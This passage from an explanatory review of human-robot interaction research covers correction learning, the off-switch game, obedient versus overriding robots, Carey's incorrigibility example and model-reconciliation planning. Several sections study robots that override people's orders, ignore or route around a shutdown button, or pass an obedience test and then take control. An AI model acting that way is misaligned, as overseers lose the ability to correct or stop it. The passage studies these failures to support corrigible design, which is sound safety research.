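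The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its features explain the push, and adjusts its weights accordingly:

new θ = old θ − α × P(explained) × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path).

Here α is the step size, and the weights apply to costs, so a feature gets a higher weight when her push reduces it. The standard method always sets P(explained) to 1, so it would learn from her attempt to straighten the cup that she wants the cup nearer the table.

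In a user study, another 12 people corrected the arm during four tasks. When the relevant feature was missing, the arm's final behaviour was significantly closer to what they were teaching with an estimated β than with a fixed one. When the feature was present, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the estimated β, but they didn't rate the robot as any better at understanding or completing the task. One would expect this from a robot that ignores corrections it can't explain, because it avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn that the cup should be upright.

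The researchers calibrated the robot on corrections already labelled as explained or unexplained, so a designer would need similar data. The signal can also produce false alarms. According to the robot's formula, the best way to keep the cup close to the table is to lower it at once and then move it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like noise. After one such demonstration the robot was still uncertain what the person wanted, but it reached the right answer from all 12 together.

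### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Sometimes the robot's model includes the right feature, but the person's demonstrations reveal little about it. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances even though she wants to protect the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β for how closely the person attends to it. Her behaviour depends on this β multiplied by the feature's weight, so the robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't attending to it.

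The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. It gives the new demonstrations more weight when learning about that feature and relies on the old ones for the other features.

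In simulations, this worked better than asking about random features. In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. When the robot named the feature, the true reward of the paths it chose rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward fell by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot only showed them what it had learned.

Most of this advantage came from the weighting, which the researchers had used only when the robot named the feature. When they applied it under all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Without the weighting, even demonstrations that followed a question made the result worse, by 0.017. Asking is still useful because it gives the robot a reason to infer that the person was attending to that feature. But the robot in this study always named the right feature, and the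 method can only ask about features already on its list, so it would not have helped the arm that had no information about people's bodies.

### When a wrong model predicts well

All these methods need the person to do something that is unlikely under the machine's model. The woman who walks past a new café because she hasn't noticed it is doing what the model predicts, so each morning the machine becomes more confident in a model that has her preference backwards. The noise parameter can also absorb the effect of a bias, as it did when a machine with the wrong discount factor concluded that someone hardly ever made mistakes.

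Bobu and colleagues found this problem in their own data. They changed the person's starting position, kept the arm's route the same, and again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of the paths also stayed well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other paths went close to the laptop, and the robot was less confident when it used all 12 together. Varied demonstrations can therefore expose the error, but Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of candidate rewards makes it harder to detect, because more rewards can explain any one demonstration.

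Even a machine with the right model of a person can predict her actions well without knowing her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant that reads her action literally can remain unsure of her goal when the action is the best one for two different goals, however rational she is.

### Letting a person switch the machine off

People may see that a machine is about to do harm even when the machine does not predict any. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when a robot has a reason to let people stop it. The robot can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

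Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know which value is right. The person does, but she makes the wrong decision with probability e. The expected values are

acting: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

waiting: 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e.

The robot should wait if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. If its model of the person has the wrong value for e, it may make the wrong choice.

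| True error rate | Error rate the robot assumes | What it does | Value | Best possible value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Acts | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Waits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Here the robot loses three times as much by underrating the person as by overrating her. As long as she does no worse than a coin toss, the robot can lose up to 0.4 by wrongly acting but at most 0.1 by wrongly waiting.

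If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.9, acting is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.9 − e. The robot then loses at most 0.1 by acting when it should have waited, but it loses 0.4 by waiting for someone who decides at random. Overrating people is therefore the more harmful mistake when the robot's plans are usually good, though it is the safer one when they are doubtful.

More generally, if the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, the robot should wait when the person's error rate e is below 1 − p, the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. The same result appears in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), where a robot has less reason to allow a shutdown if it is very certain what a person wants and knows that she is irrational.

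This result is reassuring only if the robot's certainty is justified. Suppose the robot puts the probability that its action is good at 0.95 when the true probability is 0.6, and it correctly believes that e is 0.1. It values acting at 0.90 and waiting at 0.85, so it acts and gets 0.2 on average, when waiting would have given it 0.5. The person may also lack information that the robot has, a case studied in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

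### Orders that look like mistakes

A robot usually has to learn how good its plans are from the same people who might stop it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, updates its estimate of the person's reward function, and then either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer. With a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If she makes mistakes, it does better, because it can learn from many orders which ones don't match her goals.

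Milli and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a wrong β can change what the otherwise optimal Bayesian robot does but never changes what a maximum likelihood robot does. Suppose a Bayesian robot starts out 80% sure that a woman prefers tea to coffee, and she orders coffee. The two drinks differ in value by 1. If the robot assumes β = 5, it becomes 97% sure that she prefers coffee and brings it. If it assumes β = 1, it remains 60% sure that she prefers tea and brings her tea. A maximum likelihood robot has no prior to weigh against her order, so it brings coffee with either β.

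Missing features are more dangerous. Suppose three cafés are one, two and three streets away, and their prices rise in equal steps with distance. The robot considers only price and distance, and whatever weights it gives them, it rates either the first café or the third at least as highly as the second. If the woman orders it to go to the second because that one is quiet, the robot overrides her unless all three cafés tie.

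In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of them disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. The disadvantage, as Bobu and colleagues describe, is that a richer model can explain almost anything, so its errors are harder to detect.

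Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. With the right features, a maximum likelihood robot should nearly always choose the same action as the first order it receives, because some set of weights usually makes that order the best choice. Their robot obeys the first ten orders even when its own estimates favor a different action. For each one, it then estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If it often would not have, it goes on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

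Bobu and colleagues' robot can discard a correction it doesn't understand, whereas this robot follows an order it doesn't understand. Neither draws a conclusion about the person's goals. Discarding makes sense if she bumped into the arm by accident, and obeying makes sense if she gave the order deliberately, but a robot that can't explain what she did may also be unable to tell whether she meant to do it.

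### A sign error and a shutdown button

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can remove a robot's reason to defer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot and a person share a reward function that only the person knows. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), following Soares and colleagues, defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite any incentive to resist.

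In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely. In 10% of cases, a sign error by the programmers makes the robot believe the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ.

The faulty robot values the risky option at 2 or 54, so it always prefers it to the safe one. The person's orders can give the robot information about θ, but no value of θ would change this preference. When θ is 1, the robot causes a loss of 50. This happens in 5% of cases, which makes an average loss of 2.5 over all cases, while the other cases together contribute at most 1.45.

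A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to respond to it. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, so it ignores the instruction. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems about deference, because they assume that the robot learns correctly from what people tell it.

The test with ten orders can also fail. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, so the robot's predictions appear perfect. After the test, the robot takes control and always performs the bad one, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

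### Imposing deference

Designers can instead build the robot so that it always stops when told to, whatever its model implies. In Carey's game, the person orders the safe option and presses the button if the robot takes the risky one. A correct robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

This works only if the robot can't avoid the button. If there is another route to the risky option, the faulty robot takes it because it expects to lose reward if someone stops it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates a different problem, since a large enough reward makes even a correct robot shut itself down and do nothing useful. Carey also considers giving the robot, when it stops, the reward it expected from continuing. The robot then accepts the button if avoiding it would lose a little reward, but avoids it if that would gain a little, for example because it can reuse the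 button's parts.

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a robot that has a slight incentive to keep the module working. He thinks creating that incentive is feasible but doesn't show how to do it. The proposal still reduces how much the designers have to get right, because a mistake in the reward function, the prior or the list of actions no longer makes the shutdown button fail unless it also leads the robot to avoid or disable the button.

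Deference also leads to worse outcomes when the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches to manual driving by accident. In the off-switch example with a probability of 0.6, a robot that always waits for the person's decision earns 0.6 − e, where e is the person's error rate, whatever its model of people. Always waiting therefore beats acting alone only if e is below 0.4. A designer can estimate e in trials where she already knows the right decision, without modeling how people decide.

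## When the machine is wrong about what the person expects of it

A person who can switch a robot off judges its plan by what she believes about the robot and its surroundings. If those beliefs are wrong, she may mistake a good plan for a fault and stop the robot. To avoid this, the robot needs to estimate her beliefs, and that estimate can be wrong too.

### Three models

Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and their colleagues base their approach to human-aware planning on three models. Each describes a planning problem, with a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions and their costs. The first is the robot's model of its own task, the second is the person's model of her task, and the third is her mental model of the robot, which consists of the situation, goal and abilities she attributes to it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in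 *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the robot has only approximations of the last two.

The second model helps a robot be useful. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) imagine a rescue robot whose teammate has found a victim but doesn't know where to find a medical kit. The robot is too busy to deliver its own kit, so it leaves the kit in a hallway she will pass through and tells her it is there. The third model matters when she watches the robot and tries to understand what it does.

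### A commander with an old map

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) uses the running example of a robot searching a damaged building. A commander outside follows it on a map from before the disaster. The robot has to get from P1 to P17, and her map is wrong in three places. She thinks the passage from P16 to P17 is clear, but it is blocked. She thinks fire blocks the passage from P2 to P3, but it is clear. She thinks the door at P8 is locked, but it isn't. She and the robot both know about rubble between P5 and P6, which the robot can clear with a lot of work.

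The commander expects the robot to go through P7, P15 and P16. The robot's best route goes through P2 and P3.

One response is explicable planning, in which the robot chooses a plan close to what she expects. It can't take the route she has in mind, but it can clear the rubble, a plan that works on both maps. She will need no explanation to see that this plan is possible, though she may still wonder why the robot didn't go through P16.

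The other response is model reconciliation. The robot keeps its best plan and looks for the smallest set of facts E such that

the plan is optimal in (her mental model + E).

Here E contains two facts: the passage from P2 to P3 is clear, and the passage from P16 to P17 is blocked. If the robot told her only the first, she would think its route was possible but slower than the one through P16.

A robot can also explain through its actions. If it opens the door at P8 while she watches, she learns that the door was unlocked. Sreedharan and colleagues assign a cost of 10 to an ordinary step, 20 to going through a door and 50 to clearing rubble. The table shows the cost of making each route look best.

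| Route | Travel cost | Facts to tell her | Total if a fact costs 1 | Total if a fact costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through P2 and P3 | 80 | 2 | 82 | 280 |
| Through the door at P8 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 200 |
| Through the rubble | 100 or more | 1 | 101 or more | 200 or more |

Between these two routes, the planner chooses the first unless the penalty for telling her a fact is more than 20, in which case it chooses the second.

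### How people responded

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, had earlier proposed a formula for this compromise. The robot minimises

number of facts explained + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan).

If α is 0.05, for example, the robot will accept a detour costing up to 20 to avoid explaining one fact.

They tested the idea with 27 people who played the commander in a game. Each player saw plans drawn on 12 maps and had to decide whether each plan was the best available. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and each explanation took away 5. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. Fully explicable plans, which match people's expectations completely, needed none but had a cost of 16, almost three times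 that of the best plans.

People asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable, but still did about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these remaining requests partly to the game, which made people cautious, and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route on any map. Compromise plans prompted about as many requests as the robot's best plans. However, 27 people with 12 maps each can have seen at most 324 plans, and the paper counts 382 in one category alone, so these rates may be unreliable. The study also gave each participant the map that the robot assumed she had, so it could not test what happens when the robot's estimate is wrong.

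Finding a good compromise can take a long time, because every possible explanation changes the mental model and creates a new planning problem. On two standard test tasks, the search took 1 to 45 seconds when the robot's model and the mental model differed in two places, and 53 seconds to 93 minutes when they differed in ten. Sreedharan and colleagues speed up the search by treating each explanation as one more action in a single planning problem. Their planner solved 39 of 75 test problems within the time limit, compared with 22 for an approximate version of the older search.

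### When the robot is wrong about her map

Both responses assume that the robot knows the commander's mental model. If its estimate of that model is wrong, it either clears the rubble and tells her that the passage from P16 to P17 is blocked, or takes its best route and tells her both facts.

| What she really believes | How the rubble route looks to her | How the robot's best route looks to her |
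|---|---|---|
| What the robot estimates | Best | Best |
| The passage from P2 to P3 is clear | Needlessly slow | Best, though she already knew one of the facts |
| The robot is too wide for the passage from P2 to P3 | Best | Impossible |
| The robot can't clear rubble | Impossible | Best |

In the second row, the robot does extra work to meet an expectation the person doesn't have, and that work confuses her. In the third row, the robot's explanation leaves out the one fact she needed, so she may stop the robot when it is doing the right thing.

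Leaving out a fact can make the whole plan look wrong, whereas including an unnecessary one usually only takes extra time. If the robot takes its best route, it can always avoid this problem by telling her every way its model might differ from hers, because she would then judge the plan by the same model. This doesn't work for the rubble route, which looks worse the more she knows about the building.

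### Explanations that work for every possible map

A robot that represents its uncertainty about what a person expects can plan for several possible mental models at once. If the person may be right or wrong about each of k facts, there are up to 2^k possible models, so two facts give up to four models and ten give up to 1,024.

On a map, the robot only has to check the most pessimistic possible commander, who thinks every doubtful passage is blocked, and the most optimistic, who thinks they are all clear. If, after the explanation, the pessimist accepts that a route is possible and the optimist sees no better one, the route looks best to everyone in between. With the passages from P2 to P3 and from P16 to P17 in doubt, the pessimist needs to hear that the first is clear and the optimist needs to hear that the second is blocked, so an explanation with both facts works for all four possible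 commanders.

The explanation may be longer than necessary. If the four possibilities are equally likely, she needs only one of the two facts on average. But if each question or fact takes one message, asking her about each passage first would take three messages on average, while explaining both facts takes two. A question is worthwhile if the answer settles many facts at once. Suppose ten facts are in doubt and there is an even chance that she has received a new survey of the building. Asking about the survey, and explaining all ten facts only if she hasn't seen it, takes six messages on average instead of ten.

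A less demanding approach is to make the plan more convincing to the person without guaranteeing that she accepts it. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), the machine represents its uncertainty about the person's model as a probability distribution. An explanation has to make the claim it supports more probable under that distribution. A rise from 40% to 41% would count, so a designer also has to consider the size of the gain.

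### Learning her expectations from conversation

Few people could write down everything they believe about a robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that the user's mental model is known when a robot assists people. Its method gives a language model the user's question and the robot's own records, and has it predict how the user's model differs from the robot's. For instance, if the commander asks why the robot didn't go through P16, she probably thinks the passage beyond it is clear. The prediction is still an estimate, but it is based on a question she asked, so the method can't help if she stops the robot without asking anything.

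The robot's own map may also be out of date. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, therefore do not assume that either side starts with a correct model. A language model helps the person and the robot exchange missing facts through dialogue. The researchers propose to measure how the accuracy of each side's model, and the agreement between the two, change with each round. Their experimental design gives both sides correct but incomplete information, and filling gaps is easier than persuading someone to give up a false belief. Agreement alone would be a poor measure of success, because a robot could agree perfectly with the commander by adopting her mistake about the fire.

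### What a person missed while she was away

Mental models also go out of date during a shared task. In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022), a person and a robot cook pasta together. While she fetches the pasta from another room, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. When she returns, she can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted. She won't add the pasta until she knows the water is salted, so the robot tells her.

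The robot speaks only when its beliefs and the person's differ about which actions she could take next or what effects they would have. It then searches for the smallest set of facts that would remove that difference, and does not correct her other false beliefs.

Favier and colleagues tested the planner on cooking and on a task in which the pair packed boxes, with 512 starting situations for each. In 87.5% of these, the person's beliefs differed from the robot's. The planner always found a workable plan, while an older planner that ignored such differences found one in 21.8% of cases. Only 61.9% of its plans included communication, so in at least a quarter of cases the person started with different beliefs and the robot didn't have to correct them.

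These are computed plans, and the same rules that guided the planner also determined what the imagined person believed. A real person may be looking at her phone when the robot adds the salt. The robot would assume she knew and say nothing, and she could wait indefinitely for it to salt the water.

*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) extends the method to people who know they have missed something. A person and a robot have to sort cubes from two tables into separate boxes. She goes to the other table for a white cube, and while she is there the robot puts a red cube in the first of two opaque boxes. As far as she knows, the red cube could be in either box, in the robot's hand or still on the table. When she returns, she can rule out the last two. The robot can then tell her that the second box is empty, or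 wait for her to ask. If the robot also has a yellow cube to put away, it can wait until she is back, so that she sees which box it uses.

The planner has separate models of the robot's task, the person's task and the person's view of the robot. It allows for the person having false beliefs about the state of the world, but assumes she is right about what the robot can do and how the robot breaks the task into steps. If she thought the robot couldn't put cubes into boxes by itself, none of the possibilities the planner considers would match her view of the robot. She might go looking for the red cube instead of asking about the boxes.

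Keeping track of the possibilities is also slow. With two cubes and opaque boxes, planning took 14 seconds. With three cubes, it took about 16 minutes if the robot could take up to two actions while she was away, and about three and a half hours if it could take four. Shekhar and colleagues had not yet tested this framework with users, though they had tested an earlier one.

### Objectives written for a different machine

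A person's wrong mental model of a machine can also affect what they ask it for. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, describe someone who asks a robot for tea and suggests that it fetch a ladder and climb it to get the good tea leaves from the cupboard. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot works out what her plan would achieve if her beliefs were true, which includes tea made from good leaves and a ladder beside the cupboard. It then asks which of these results she cares about. In this example it asked an average of 4.2 of a possible 8 questions. In 13 of 25 standard planning problems, the method asked none, because the machine could achieve everything the person's plan would have achieved.

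Mechergui and Sreedharan's later paper, *Expectation Alignment* (2024), applies the idea to reward functions. A person has expectations about which states the robot will visit or avoid, and chooses a reward function that she thinks will produce them. The reward function is misspecified if it would work in her model of the world but allows an optimal policy in the real world that breaks one of her expectations.

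They prove that sometimes no reward function works in both models. For example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the person has mixed them up. Any reward function she approves favours the switch she thinks is safe, so the robot presses the wrong one. The proof assumes that the reward depends on which switch the robot presses. If she could reward the robot for reaching the safe state, the same reward function would work in both models.

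Their algorithm assumes that the robot knows the commander's model of the task and that she plans optimally within it. Suppose she rewards the robot for reaching P17 quickly. She also wants it to stay away from P3, where a wall may collapse, but she doesn't mention this because she thinks fire blocks the way there. On her map, no optimal route goes through P3 and every optimal route goes through P16, so the robot infers that she may want it to avoid P3 and visit P16. If no real route satisfies all these possible wishes, the robot asks about the ones that conflict, such as whether it needs to avoid P3.

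In simulated grids of up to 12 × 12 squares, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. It never broke an expectation. A simplified version of an earlier method, which treats the stated reward as a clue to the true one and can't ask questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The simulation supplied the answers, so the test doesn't show how well people would answer.

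The guarantee also depends on the robot having the right estimate of her model. Suppose it wrongly assumes that she has seen the new survey. On that map, the optimal route to P17 goes through P3. The robot concludes that she doesn't mind it going there, because otherwise she would have chosen a different reward function. It therefore drives under the unstable wall without asking her.
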